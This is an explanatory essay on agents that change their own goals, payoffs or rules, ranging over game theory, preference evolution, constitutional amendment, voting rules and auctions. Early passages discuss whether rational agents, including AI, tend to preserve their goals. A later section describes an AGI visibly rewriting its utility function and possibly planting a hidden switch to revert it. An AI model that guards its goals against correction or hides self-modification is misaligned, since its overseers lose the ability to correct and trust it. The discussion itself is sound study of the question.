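He gives the example of Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it. On Monday she abandons the goal, and on Tuesday she declines a piece. This is a failure by the goal she used to have, but not by any goal she has on Tuesday.

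This is hard to turn into a rule for choosing between options. Suppose Ronya gives weight to a goal only while she has it, and that if she keeps her goal, she has a 10% chance of forgetting it and declining the cake. She should abandon the goal if she wants to minimize expected failures (0 rather than 0.1), but keep it if she wants to maximize expected successes (0.9 rather than 0). Southan's claim that abandonment is permissible avoids this problem only because it doesn't rank the two options. An agent that has to choose by maximizing something needs a more definite standard.

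Southan accepts that keeping a goal is usually useful for achieving it, and that an agent may have other reasons to keep one. Someone who believes that murder is wrong has a moral reason not to become someone who wants to murder. Someone whose well-being depends on having consistent values has a reason to keep caring about consistency. But neither reason follows from means-rationality alone, and an artificial agent might have neither moral beliefs nor well-being.

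In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to test the convergence thesis and reaches a conclusion closer to Bostrom's. Gallow finds that instrumental rationality biases agents towards preserving their intrinsic desires, even if those desires are selected at random. A bias allows exceptions, so the finding supports a prediction about what agents tend to do, not a requirement for every rational agent.

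One of Southan's critics expects the systems that people are likely to build to judge the future by their own present values, because people roughly do this, current AI systems seem to do it a bit, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. Southan finds this plausible and objects only that it relies on assumptions about how an agent came to exist, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom wanted a conclusion that would hold even for an agent unlike any we know.

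## Payoffs that several players negotiate or commit to

A realistic agent acting alone has no reason to replace its payoff function with one that would make it act differently. It may have a reason when there are other agents, because they may treat it differently after the change. Players can also sign contracts before they play, which change each other's payoffs without changing anyone's preferences. In both cases the game usually still has an equilibrium, because the players judge the change by their underlying payoffs, which stay the same.

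### Binding side payments

The economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie published a model of such contracts in 2005. It adds a stage before the game:

1. All the players announce binding promises at the same time. A promise states how much one player will pay another if a particular combination of acts occurs. Players can promise only their own money.
2. Everyone sees the promises and the new payoff table that they create.
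3. The players choose their acts, and the payments follow automatically.

In equilibrium, the players' actions must be best replies to each other under whatever payoffs the promises produce. No player can gain by making a different promise, given how everyone would then play.

Suppose the numbers in the prisoner's dilemma (6 each for mutual silence, 1 each for mutual confession, and 7 and 0 if only one confesses) are sums of money. Each player now promises to pay the other 2 if they alone confess:

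| | Player 2 keeps quiet | Player 2 confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 keeps quiet** | 6, 6 | 2, 5 |
| **Player 1 confesses** | 5, 2 | 1, 1 |

Keeping quiet is now each player's best reply, whatever the other does. A player could instead withdraw the promise, confess, and pay the other to keep quiet. But the other player can get 1 by confessing too, so the bribe must exceed 1, which leaves the briber with less than 6. No other promise would earn a player more than 6, so mutual silence is an equilibrium.

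This fails if a lone confessor gets 9 instead of 7. A player can then confess, pay the other slightly more than 1 to stay silent, and keep almost 8. The other player can't prevent this with a promise, because the briber can promise to refund whatever the other pays. Each player can therefore secure almost 8, but their payoffs never total more than 12, so no pair of definite promises is an equilibrium. In any equilibrium, the players must randomize over their promises. They fail to secure mutual silence even though contracts cost nothing and neither player has private information.

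A player's *solo payoff* is the most they can guarantee themselves by making promises when nobody else makes any. It is 6 in the first version and 8 in the second. Turrini (2016), in *Endogenous games with goals*, summarizes Jackson and Wilkie's result that, with two players, an equilibrium of the original game survives the addition of side payments if and only if it gives each player at least their solo payoff. Mutual confession gives each player only 1, so it doesn't survive in either version.

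With three players, nobody can refund money that one of the others owes to the third. Suppose a lone confessor still gets 9, and add a bystander who has no acts to choose and starts with 0. Each suspect makes two promises:

- "If I alone confess, I will pay 5 to the other suspect and 5 to the bystander."
- "If I alone keep quiet, I will pay 2 to the bystander."

Mutual silence is an equilibrium again. A lone confessor ends up with 9 − 10 = −1, and a suspect who alone keeps quiet ends up with 5 − 2 = 3, so keeping quiet is the best reply to either act. If player 1 withdraws her promises and tries to bribe player 2, player 2 still owes the bystander 2 for keeping quiet alone. The bribe must now be more than 3, which leaves her with less than 6. The bystander can't profit by bribing someone to confess, because it would collect 7 and have to pay at least 7 to raise the confessor's −1 to 6.

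Promises to third parties can also sustain bad outcomes. Jackson and Wilkie proved that with three or more players, every pure-strategy equilibrium remains an equilibrium, including mutual confession.

In all these cases, the players compare sums of money at both stages. Like a court, they can change the payoff from an act but not how a player ranks payoffs.

### Goals that money can't outweigh

Turrini extends the model to agents that put a goal before any amount of money. In his main example, two robots, Ann and Bob, face a heavy block that they can move only together. Ann wants the block lifted and moved to the left, while Bob wants only to try to lift it. Lifting uses 5 units of Ann's energy and 10 of Bob's, and moving the block uses another 3 of Ann's and 10 of Bob's. Each robot puts its goal first and otherwise saves energy.

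Without side payments, Bob tries to lift the block and then stops. Ann foresees this and does nothing. If she could transfer energy to Bob, she might offer him 20 units to help move the block. Both would achieve their goals, with Ann using 28 units and Bob none. But Ann would rather offer 11, or 10.5, and there is no smallest offer above 10. The solution depends on how Bob breaks a tie, as it does with a later self who is indifferent about a project. If Bob helps when Ann offers exactly 10, she has no reason to offer anything else, and this is an equilibrium.

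Turrini gives such agents a payoff function by adding a "boost" that places every outcome that satisfies an agent's goal above every outcome that doesn't. The boost depends on the other payoffs, which side payments can change. Suppose an agent gets 0 everywhere before the boost, and the boost makes its goal worth 3 more than the best alternative, so the goal is worth 3. If the agent promises to give away 2 whenever it misses the goal, the alternatives fall to −2 and the goal's payoff falls to 1, although the goal itself hasn't changed.

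This undermines the result for three or more players. Promises to third parties normally protect an equilibrium by making bribes too expensive. But an agent with enough resources will pay any bribe to reach its goal, since the boost makes it prefer reaching the goal however much it pays. Turrini shows that some equilibria therefore don't survive, even with three agents.

In some earlier models, an agent can also raise its own score by promising payments it never has to make. An agent that reaches its goal scores the cost of its worst possible outcome, minus the cost of the actual outcome, plus a small bonus. If the worst outcome costs 10 and the actual one costs nothing, the score is slightly above 10. The agent can raise this to slightly above 15 by promising to give away 5 more in the worst outcome, which never happens. Turrini gives a three-player game in which each player has a dominant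 strategy that achieves their own goal, but this equilibrium doesn't survive, because someone can always gain by promising more.

That agent is in the same position as the self-scoring agent with no cap on its scores, because there is no largest promise.

### Adopting a preference to influence others

Promises can also help someone who makes them to an outsider. Suppose a car is worth 10 to a buyer and 6 to its owner. Before they negotiate, the buyer signs a contract to give a charity 5 if she pays more than 7. At a price of 8 she would now lose 3, so the owner can either accept 7 or keep the car. (If the owner has meanwhile signed a similar contract not to accept less than 9, there is no sale.)

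The economist Thomas Schelling made this idea central to the theory of bargaining: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he thought of it as a graduate student while reading reviews of the first major book on game theory, though not the book itself.

A preference can bind a person in the same way as a contract. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2002), in *What to Maximize If You Must*, study players whose preferences differ from their *material* payoffs, meaning what they actually gain in money or offspring. One of their examples fits two firms that each choose how much to produce. If a firm produces *x* and its rival produces *y*, the firm's profit is

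(100 − *y*/2 − *x*) × *x*.

If both firms maximize profit, each produces 40 and earns 1,600. Now suppose firm 1 is overconfident and imagines that each unit earns more than it does:

| Imagined extra per unit | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Firm 1's actual profit | Profit firm 1 imagines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 7.5 | 44 | 39 | 1,606 | 1,936 |
| 30 | 56 | 36 | 1,456 | 3,136 |
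| 7.5, unknown to firm 2 | 43.75 | 40 | 1,586 | 1,914 |

With an error of 7.5, firm 1 produces 44. If firm 2 still produced 40, firm 1's profit would fall by 16. But firm 2 knows that firm 1 will produce more, so it cuts its output to 39, which adds 22 to firm 1's profit. Firm 1's profit therefore rises by 6, even though the firm no longer chooses its output to maximize that profit.

The last row shows that firm 1 benefits from its overconfidence only if firm 2 knows about it. Otherwise, firm 2 has no reason to cut its output, and firm 1 loses from its mistake with no offsetting gain.

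Material payoff, rather than imagined profit, is the standard here for how overconfident a firm should be. Imagined profit rises steadily with the error, so a firm that used it to choose its own preferences would have no reason to stop at 7.5, even though its material payoff falls if it goes as far as 30.

Heifetz and colleagues prove that this example is typical. In almost every game, some amount of almost any kind of distortion raises a player's material payoff. At an equilibrium, a tiny change in a player's own act has almost no direct effect on that player's payoff, because the act was already the best available, but the resulting change in the opponent's act usually does affect it. In some games the helpful distortion is spite instead of altruism. The proof requires smooth payoffs and an equilibrium away from the edges of the available acts, so it doesn't cover games with finitely many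 acts, where a slight distortion may change nothing.

Both firms may distort their preferences. Heifetz and colleagues show that if more profitable types become more common over time, the population settles on a single degree of overconfidence, about 5.3 with these numbers. Each firm then produces about 42 and earns about 1,551, which is less than it would earn if both maximized profit. Neither firm would earn more by becoming unbiased alone, since its rival would respond by producing more.

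If firms can see each other's preferences in only half of their encounters, the figure falls to about 2.6. If they never can, it is 0. In another version, firms can exaggerate their overconfidence, but each firm's payoff falls by the square of the difference between its displayed and true overconfidence. The population then settles at a true overconfidence of about 4.2 and a displayed overconfidence of about 5.3.

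### Preferences that spread by success

The model of overconfident firms follows an approach that the economists Werner Guth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992. Players choose the acts that are best by their own preferences, but preferences spread according to material success. *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* (Guth, 1995) uses this approach to explain why people retaliate when it is too late to prevent the harm. Individuals who want to retaliate can be more successful than those who don't, because an opponent who knows that they will retaliate has a reason not to harm them.

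In 2007, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya examined how much players have to know about each other's preferences. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) describes as surprising their result that even a strict equilibrium, in which every alternative act is worse, may not be stable if players occasionally see each other's preferences in full.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how this can happen. Suppose everyone in a population confesses and gets 1. A few newcomers have a constant payoff function, so every act is a best reply for them, and they can keep quiet when they recognize each other and confess otherwise. They get 1 in most encounters, like everyone else, but 6 when two of them recognize each other, so they spread. The constant function doesn't determine how the newcomers behave, but some behaviors still earn them a higher material payoff than others.

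Pardo shows that the result depends on how much each observation reveals. If the signals are almost uninformative, every strict equilibrium is stable, no matter how often players receive signals.

*Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2019) reviews this literature and finds that evolution favours people who maximize their own material payoff only when preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed. If people with the same rare preferences meet more often than chance would predict, for instance because their families live near each other, evolution favours a partly Kantian concern, which gives some weight to what would happen if others acted in the same way. If everyone knows everyone's preferences, pure material self-interest is unstable in virtually all games.

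### An agent that edits its preferences on purpose

Unlike evolution, an artificial agent might choose its preferences deliberately. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that a rational artificial agent should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to make it better off as judged by its current one. This would usually require that the agent cares how others treat it and that they can at least partly observe its utility function.

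In one of their examples, the agent wants Alice to be nice and promises to reward her for it. She doesn't believe the promise, because the agent will have no reason to keep it once she has been nice. Suppose her being nice adds 10 to the agent's utility and rewarding her subtracts 3. If the agent visibly changes its utility function so that breaking its promise subtracts 5, it will reward her, and Alice can rely on that. By its old utility function, the agent gets 10 − 3 = 7 instead of 0.

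This is consistent with the theorem that a realistic agent never adopts a policy whose actions are worse by its original utility function. In the theorem's model, the environment responds only to the agent's actions in the world, so nobody can reward the agent for having a particular utility function.

Alice also has to believe that the agent won't change back after she has been nice. Its new function gives it a reason not to, since changing back would lead it to break its word. But before making the change, the agent could have set itself to return to its old function automatically. In a story by Miller and colleagues, an agent that has come to care about people searches its own code for such a switch, in case its earlier self planted one. They also note that others may trust an agent's reputation less if it can rewrite what it wants.

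Miller and colleagues predict that agents in fierce competition would end up with nearly the same utility function, one suited to influencing the others. The population of overconfident firms also converges on one type, but the firms share a game and a material payoff from the start. Miller and colleagues consider more varied agents, but they argue informally, without a model that shows when convergence would occur.

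### Bargaining over the payoffs themselves

Players may also try to agree on what each of them should value. Nash proposed a solution to bargaining problems in 1950, but it takes two things as given. One is each player's payoff function, and the other is the *disagreement point*, the payoffs they get if talks fail. The solution is the agreement that maximizes

(player 1's payoff − player 1's disagreement payoff) × (player 2's payoff − player 2's disagreement payoff).

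Suppose they are dividing $100, with $*x* for player 1 and $*y* for player 2. The recommended split depends on both inputs:

| Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff | If talks fail | Recommended split |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | *y* | both get $0 | $50, $50 |
| *x* | √*y* | both get $0 | $66.67, $33.33 |
| *x* | 10√*y* | both get $0 | $66.67, $33.33 |
| *x* | *y* | player 2 gets $20 | $40, $60 |

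In the second row, each extra dollar matters less to player 2 than the one before, and she gets a smaller share. In the third row, multiplying her payoffs by 10 doesn't change the split, because it multiplies every product by 10. Nash's solution therefore doesn't require a common scale for comparing two people's payoffs.

Nash bargaining, which selects the agreement with the largest product of the players' gains, requires each player's payoffs to be on the same scale across all agreements. Suppose there are two possible agreements, and both players get 0 if they choose neither. Agreement A leaves player 2's payoff function alone and gives each player 4. Agreement B gives player 2 a new payoff function, and the payoffs are 6 for player 1 and 2 for player 2, measured by the new function. The products are 16 and 12, so A is chosen. Doubling the new function only changes its units, but it raises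 B's product to 6 × 4 = 24, so B is chosen instead. If player 2's payoffs from both agreements had been measured by one fixed function, doubling it would have given products of 32 and 24, and A would still have been chosen.

The disagreement point causes a similar problem. Suppose an agreement would make player 2 content with anything, so that her new function gives every outcome 1, including a failure of the talks. She gains nothing from agreeing if failure is scored by her new function, but she gains 1 if it is scored by her old function, which gives it 0. The formula doesn't specify which score to use. If both players can adopt such a function and failure keeps its old score of 0, every division of the $100 has a product of 1 × 1 = 1. Scores are capped at 1, so no product can be larger, and the solution allows any split.

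The players could use their incumbent payoff functions instead. This makes the problem well posed, but it assumes that the preferences they happen to bring to the talks should decide the result. It also gives them a reason to change or misreport those preferences beforehand. If player 2 values money as √*y* but convinces player 1 that she values it as *y*, her share rises from $33.33 to $50, which she prefers under either function.

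The players could also use a measure that neither can alter, such as money. The $50 split then follows if both would get nothing without an agreement. This assumes that they accept money as the measure of success, which may be what they disagree about. Two founders, for example, might be negotiating over whether their company should pursue profit or scientific discovery. An arbitrator could rank the possible objectives, but the founders would have to accept the arbitrator's standard, and the arbitrator may have a stake in the answer.

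Any of these substitutes still needs a disagreement point. Using the status quo assumes that the present arrangement is a fair starting point, and it rewards whoever depends least on an agreement. Nash later let the players choose threats before they bargain, which makes the disagreement point part of the game. In the last row of the table, suppose player 1 can commit to a threat that would cost her $5 and player 2 $20 if the talks failed. The disagreement payoffs change from 0 and 20 to −5 and 0, and player 1's share rises from $40 to $47.50, although she never carries out the threat. Both players can calculate a threat's value because the same payoff functions apply to threats and agreements.

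The players could also settle on an objective by tossing a coin or taking a vote. A coin toss produces a result without a payoff function, but someone has to choose the two objectives it decides between. In a vote, the players still need preferences to decide how to vote. Either way, they must already accept the procedure or have some way of choosing one.

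## Rules that govern their own change, and referees with a stake

If players use one rule to choose another, they also need a way to choose the first rule. Alameddine (1990), in *Some Problems of Infinite Regress in Social-Choice Models*, describes this problem for whole societies. A society chooses its institutions through a process that is itself an institution, so it has to choose that process through another, and so on. The philosopher David Gauthier, for example, derived principles of justice from a bargain in which all parties can advance their interests equally well. Alameddine objects that fair bargaining is already a principle of justice, so the parties would have to agree on it in an earlier bargain, which would need its own rules.

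According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments*, a regress can count against a theory either because it reveals a separate fault or because the regress itself is objectionable. This regress looks objectionable in itself, because a society that had to settle every earlier choice first would never choose anything. But parliaments and clubs change their own procedures, so something must stop the regress in practice.

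### Nomic

In *A Game of Self-Amendment*, the philosopher Peter Suber describes Nomic, a game he invented in 1982 in which changing the rules is a move. On each turn, a player proposes a rule change, everyone votes on it, and the player throws a die and adds the result to their score. The first player to reach 100 points wins. Suber made the scoring rule boring so that players would soon amend it.

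FOLDOC's *Initial Set of Rules of Nomic*, an entry in an online dictionary of computing, lists 16 "immutable" rules and 13 "mutable" ones. Players can change an immutable rule too, but they must first vote to make it mutable. Rule 115 permits rule changes that amend or repeal their own authority. Rule 114 forbids players to ban all further rule changes, but they could make Rule 114 mutable and then repeal it.

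Rule 101 requires players to obey the rules. A German philosopher wrote to Suber to suggest that at least this rule should be unamendable. Suber thought this missed the point of the game, because he had written the rule down so that players could amend it.

Douglas Hofstadter, who published Nomic in his *Scientific American* column, had argued, however, in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that a system that can act on its own rules still rests on an "inviolate" level that it can't reach. A person can change how she thinks, for instance, but her thinking can't change the principles by which her neurons work.

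Suber and Hofstadter can both be right. Suppose the players repeal Rule 101 and then go on voting and keeping score as before. No written rule now requires them to, so they must be doing it out of habit or because they want to keep playing. The players can amend every written rule, but they didn't vote for their practice of following whatever rules are in force. Ashby's argument about self-organizing systems has the same form, since "follow the current rules" stays the same while the rules change.

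A player's reasons for voting for one proposal over another come from her own aims, not from that practice. Suppose she has 80 points, her opponent has 20, and someone proposes that the lowest score should win. If she wants to win, she should vote against it. If she mostly wants an amusing game, she may vote for it. The vote can change what counts as winning but not how much she cares about winning, so she can compare the proposals using a fixed payoff function.

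If a contradiction in Nomic's rules makes it impossible to tell whether a move is legal, Rule 213 awards the game to the first player who can't complete a turn. A player can therefore try to win by proposing a rule that looks harmless but contains a paradox.

### Ross's puzzle about amendment clauses

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross found a similar paradox in real constitutions. In *On Self-Reference and a Puzzle in Constitutional Law* (1969), he asked whether a constitution's amendment clause can authorize its own replacement. Suppose the clause requires a two-thirds vote, and the legislature uses it to adopt a new clause that requires three quarters. Ross treats a law's validity as a conclusion that follows from earlier law:

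1. An amendment is valid if and only if two thirds vote for it.
2. Two thirds voted for the new clause.
3. The new clause is therefore valid, so an amendment is valid if and only if three quarters vote for it.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise. A later amendment with 70% of the vote would be valid by one and invalid by the other.

Adding dates removes the contradiction, because the old clause can hold until the legislature replaces it and the new clause afterwards. But the old clause doesn't include the words "until the legislature replaces it". Ross added this condition through a more basic norm that no legislature enacts or amends. Under this norm, people must obey the authority set up by the amendment clause until that authority names a successor, then obey the successor until it names another, and so on.

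Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment*, rejects the assumption that legal validity works like mathematical proof. If every law needs an earlier law to validate it, the chain has no beginning and no law is valid. If the chain begins with axioms, they already determine everything that can be derived from them, so the law can't change. Suber says that avoiding the regress requires an exceptional rule that validates itself or draws its authority from outside the law, such as from people's acceptance of it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart relied on acceptance, and on Suber's reading he allowed it to support several rules directly, not only the most basic one. A self-amendment can then be lawful because officials and citizens accept the result, even if logicians object to it.

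Acceptance can be an equilibrium. Suppose two judges must each apply either the old amendment clause or the new one. Each gets 1 if they apply the same clause and 0 otherwise, because a split would leave nobody sure which amendments count. Both applying the new clause is an equilibrium, and so is both applying the old one. The legislature's vote doesn't change these payoffs, but it gives each judge a reason to expect the other to apply the new clause. On this account, the regress ends in what the judges want and expect, so it doesn't require a norm that nobody can amend.

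### Voting rules that survive a vote

Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, ask which voting rules would survive a vote held under those same rules. In their model, a rule is a number *s*, and a proposal to change the status quo passes if at least *s* voters support it. A rule *s* is *self-stable* if, for every other rule, fewer than *s* voters strictly prefer it to *s*.

Voters compare rules before they know what the next proposal will be. Each voter has some probability of supporting it, independently of the others, and gets 1 if the side she supports wins and 0 if it loses. A rule's value to her is therefore the probability that she will be on the winning side.

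In one example, Barberà and Jackson consider five voters. Voters 1, 2 and 3 each support a change with probability 1/2, voter 4 with probability 3/8 and voter 5 with probability 3/16. These probabilities give the following values:

| Votes needed | Voters 1, 2 and 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 | Who can replace the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.563 | 0.438 | 0.251 | any voter, since all prefer 2 |
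| 2 | 0.680 | 0.605 | 0.465 | voters 4 and 5, who prefer 3 |
| 3 | 0.678 | 0.717 | 0.717 | voters 1, 2 and 3, who prefer 2 |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.684 | 0.824 | voters 1 to 4, who prefer 3 |
| 5 | 0.509 | 0.634 | 0.821 | all five, who prefer 4 |

For example, if a change needs all five votes, voter 5 loses only when she supports a change that someone else opposes. She supports a change with probability 3/16, and the other four all support it with probability 3/64. She therefore loses with probability 3/16 × 61/64, or about 0.179, and wins with probability of about 0.821.

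None of the five rules is self-stable. If a change needs two votes, voters 4 and 5 can raise the requirement to three. Voters 1, 2 and 3 can then lower it back to two. The group is in the same position as an agent with two choices, each of which produces a payoff function that favours the other.

Many groups do have a self-stable rule. If everyone is equally likely to support a change and the number of voters is odd, majority rule is the only self-stable rule. This is true even if everyone is 99% likely to oppose change. The threshold matters to a voter only when opinion is divided, and she is then more likely to be in the larger group, so she wants the larger group to win. Barberà and Jackson also show that if a group has no self-stable rule, a group with the opposite probabilities has one. In the example, this means changing 3/8 to 5/8 and 3/16 to 13/16. Requiring four votes is then self-stable,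 because only voters 4 and 5 would want a lower threshold.

### A separate rule for amendments

Most constitutions make it harder to change the rules than to pass ordinary laws. Barberà and Jackson represent this with a pair (*s*, *S*), in which *s* votes pass ordinary proposals and *S* votes change *s*. The pair is self-stable if no other ordinary rule has the support of at least *S* voters against *s*. They prove that every group has self-stable constitutions of two kinds:

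- Ordinary proposals need a simple majority, and a change to that rule needs unanimity.
- The ordinary threshold is the median of the voters' favourite thresholds, and a change to it needs at least a majority.

The five voters can therefore keep a three-vote rule if changing it takes all five votes. They can also keep a two-vote rule if changing it takes three, because voters 4 and 5 are then one vote short. Both constitutions would last, but on average about 3.5 of the five voters get their way under the three-vote rule and about 3.1 under the two-vote rule. Majority rule always gives the highest total in this model. Self-stability therefore doesn't identify the better constitution, and Barberà and Jackson say they don't intend it to.

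A two-thirds requirement for amendments may be too low. Suppose 11 of 16 voters are 99% likely to support any change and the other five are 1% likely. The 11 want ordinary proposals to pass with fewer than a majority of votes, and they make up more than two thirds of the group, so they have enough votes to amend the rule.

The problem is worse when changing the rules is easier than making an ordinary decision under them. Until 2000, school bonds in California needed two thirds of the vote, but changing that requirement took only a simple majority. That year, Proposition 39 lowered the requirement to 55% after winning 53.4% of the vote, too little to pass a school bond under either the old requirement or the new one.

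In Barberà and Jackson's model, *S* in effect also governs changes to *S* itself and to the rules at every higher level, which stops the regress. A group of voters would change *S* only to get a different ordinary rule. If the group has fewer than *S* members, it can't make the first change, and self-stability means that no group of *S* or more agrees on an ordinary rule it prefers to the current one. The argument assumes that the voters' probabilities and payoffs stay the same while they vote on the rules.

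### Rules that choose themselves

A stricter test requires a rule to choose itself from a list of rival rules. *Self-selective social choice functions* (Koray and Slinko, 2008) explains that voters who know one another's preferences over the alternatives also have preferences over voting rules, because each voter can see which alternative each rule would choose.

Suppose nine voters must choose between A, B and C. Four rank them A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, B, A. Under plurality rule, A wins with four first places. The Borda count gives an alternative 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place, so B wins with 12 points to 8 for A and 7 for C. If the voters then use plurality rule to choose between plurality rule and the Borda count, the Borda count wins five votes to four, because five voters prefer B to A and vote for the rule that chooses B.

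The Borda count can fail in the same way. If three voters rank the alternatives A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, B wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6, while A wins under plurality rule. When the voters use the Borda count to choose between these two rules, the rule that most of them prefer wins, because there are only two options. Three of the five prefer A, so the Borda count selects plurality rule.

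Koray (2000), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, asks which rules pass this test for all voter preferences and against any rival rules. He considers rules that choose one alternative, respect unanimous agreement and don't depend on the alternatives' names. With three or more alternatives, the only such rules that always choose themselves are dictatorships, which give one fixed voter whatever she ranks first. A dictatorship passes because no rival rule can give the dictator an outcome she prefers.

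The result resembles a famous theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow considered ways of turning individual rankings of three or more alternatives into a social ranking. He showed that only a dictatorship respects unanimous preferences and also ranks each pair of alternatives without regard to how voters rank the others. Self-selection leads to a similar kind of independence:

1. Suppose a rule chooses A from A, B and C, but would choose B if only A and B were available.
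2. Let its only rival be a rule that chooses B from all three.
3. Voters who prefer A to B prefer the original rule, and the rest prefer the rival.
4. The original rule doesn't depend on names, so it treats this as a choice between A and B. It chooses the rival.

A self-selecting rule must therefore choose an alternative that it would also choose against each of the others alone. Majority voting can make this impossible. If one voter ranks the alternatives A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever alternative a rule chooses, most voters would prefer a rival rule that chose a different one.

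Koray's test is much harder to pass than Barberà and Jackson's. In theirs, the current rule stays unless enough people vote to replace it, and voters choose between only two alternatives at a time. A constitution can therefore last even if it wouldn't beat every possible rival.

### Whether the regress has a limit

Vassilakis (1992), in *Some economic applications of Scott domains*, reports that the regress of rules for choosing rules appears in Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, and that Crawford considered it intractable. Vassilakis devoted a working paper, *Rules for Changing the Rules* (1991), to this kind of problem. His solution is a single game that contains every level of the regress:

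1. Start with any suitable game. For example, two players each claim a share of a dollar, and get what they claim if the claims add up to a dollar or less. Otherwise they get nothing.
2. Build a larger game in which each player proposes a procedure for playing the first one. A procedure recommends a claim to each player, possibly at random. Each player also chooses a response rule, which turns the recommendations into an actual claim. Players don't have to obey anyone's recommendation.
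3. The players may disagree about which procedure to follow, so build a still larger game in which they propose procedures for playing the game in step 2. Repeat this without end.
4. Combine all these games into one "universal" game. Adding another round of proposals to the universal game gives a game with the same structure, so it adds nothing new.

The universal game exists only under some restrictions. Each player's strategies need an ordering from vague to precise, in which "claim between 40 and 60 cents" comes below "claim 50 cents" and a completely uninformative strategy comes below everything else. Response rules must be *Scott-continuous*, a term from the theory of programming languages. This means that as the recommendations become more precise, the response must become more precise or stay the same, and the limit of the responses must be the response to the limit of the recommendations.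 Without some restriction on response rules, no such game could exist, by Cantor's argument.

Payoffs must also be Scott-continuous. Vassilakis says the strength of this condition depends on the ordering. It excludes almost nothing if the only vague strategy is the completely uninformative one, but it is quite restrictive if every closed set of strategies counts as a vague strategy.

The payoffs in each larger game extend those of the game before. A proposal is worth whatever the resulting claims are worth in the original game, so a player who values a dollar at 1 does so at every level. The players in this regress choose procedures for reaching outcomes but never how to score them.

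Solving the regress doesn't determine how the players will divide the dollar. Every exact division is an equilibrium of the original game. If player 2 always claims half, whatever anyone recommends, player 1 can do no better than claim half too, so no proposal makes a difference. The same reasoning applies to any other division and to every further round of proposals. Vassilakis notes that the universal game will generally have many equilibria. He also defines predictions that survive the players' attempts to coordinate, but his method requires a single prediction for each game, and Nash equilibrium often allows several. He left the general case open.

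### Who guards the guardians

Once players have chosen a rule, someone has to apply it, and that person may have a stake in the result. Leonid Hurwicz helped found mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested players to a desired outcome. His 2007 Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, is about the people who enforce such rules. The title comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who doubted that a husband could trust the guards he set to watch his wife.

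Hurwicz distinguished the game a designer intends from the game people actually play. The actual game also includes illegal moves, and the enforcers are among its players. A design succeeds only if the intended result is also an equilibrium of the actual game.

Suppose a firm can clean up its waste at a cost of 6 or dump it for nothing. An inspector's job is to fine the firm 10 if it dumps. In the intended game, the firm cleans up. But the inspector earns the same salary whether or not she fines the firm, so the firm can dump its waste and offer her a bribe of 3, which she accepts.

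An auditor might prevent this. If the auditor catches a corrupt inspector with probability *q* and fines her 20, she won't accept a bribe smaller than 20*q*. The firm won't pay more than 6, since it could clean up for that amount, so it cleans up if *q* is above 0.3. But the auditor may also take bribes. The chain of guardians can end with someone who wants the rules to hold for their own sake, or it can form a loop, for instance if voters can dismiss the minister who appoints the auditor. In either case the guardians' payoff functions stay fixed, and a designer who relied on an honest inspector has left some of the possible actions out of the game.

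### An auctioneer who invents a bid

Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li's *Credible Auctions* (2020) studies a seller who runs her own auction and can break its rules whenever no bidder would notice. In a sealed second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so bidders do best to bid their true values, as in Maskin and Riley's method for breaking ties.

Suppose the bids in a second-price auction are $100 and $60. The seller should charge the winner $60, but she can claim that someone bid $99 and charge $99 instead. The winner can't detect the lie, because he knows only his own bid and the price, and both are consistent with an honest auction. Akbarpour and Li call an auction *credible* if the seller can't gain from any undetectable deviation from the rules, so the second-price auction isn't credible.

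Bidders who understand the seller's position will expect her to charge almost the whole winning bid, so they will treat the auction as a first-price auction, in which the winner pays his own bid. Suppose there are two bidders, each with a value equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. In equilibrium, each bids half his value:

1. If a bidder with value *v* bids *b*, and his rival bids half of the rival's own value, he wins whenever the rival's value is below 2*b*.
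2. This has probability 2*b*/100, and if he wins he gains *v* − *b*.
3. His expected gain is proportional to *b*(*v* − *b*), which is highest at *b* = *v*/2.

The average price is then half the average of the higher value, or $66.67/2 = $33.33. In an honest second-price auction, it would be the average of the lower value, which is also $33.33. The seller earns nothing extra on average by being able to cheat, but bidders can no longer just bid what the object is worth to them.

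The seller is a referee with a stake in the result, and yet her position is quite different from that of an agent that chooses its own payoff function. She wants money, and inventing a bid doesn't change what she wants. Bidders can therefore predict what she will do, and an equilibrium exists, although it isn't the one that the announced rules promise. (Prices have to be in whole cents, since otherwise there would be no highest price below the winning bid.)

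Akbarpour and Li prove that an auction that maximizes the seller's revenue can have at most two of three desirable properties. They assume that bidders' values come independently from the same distribution, which must meet a regularity condition, and each auction below has the minimum price that maximizes revenue:

| Auction | Each bidder submits one sealed bid | Honest bidding is always best | Credible |
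|---|---|---|---|
| **Second-price** | yes | yes | no |
| **First-price** | yes | no | yes |
| **Ascending** | no | yes | yes |

In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left. With values from $0 to $100, the best minimum price is $50. Suppose one bidder drops out at $60, leaving one other. The seller could pretend that someone else is still bidding and let the price rise to $70. But she knows only that the remaining bidder's value is between $60 and $100, so there is a 25% chance that he will drop out and she will sell nothing. She would get $52.50 on average, less than the $60 she can get for certain. In the sealed auction, she reads the winning bid before she decides whether to cheat.

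### A government that can't bind itself

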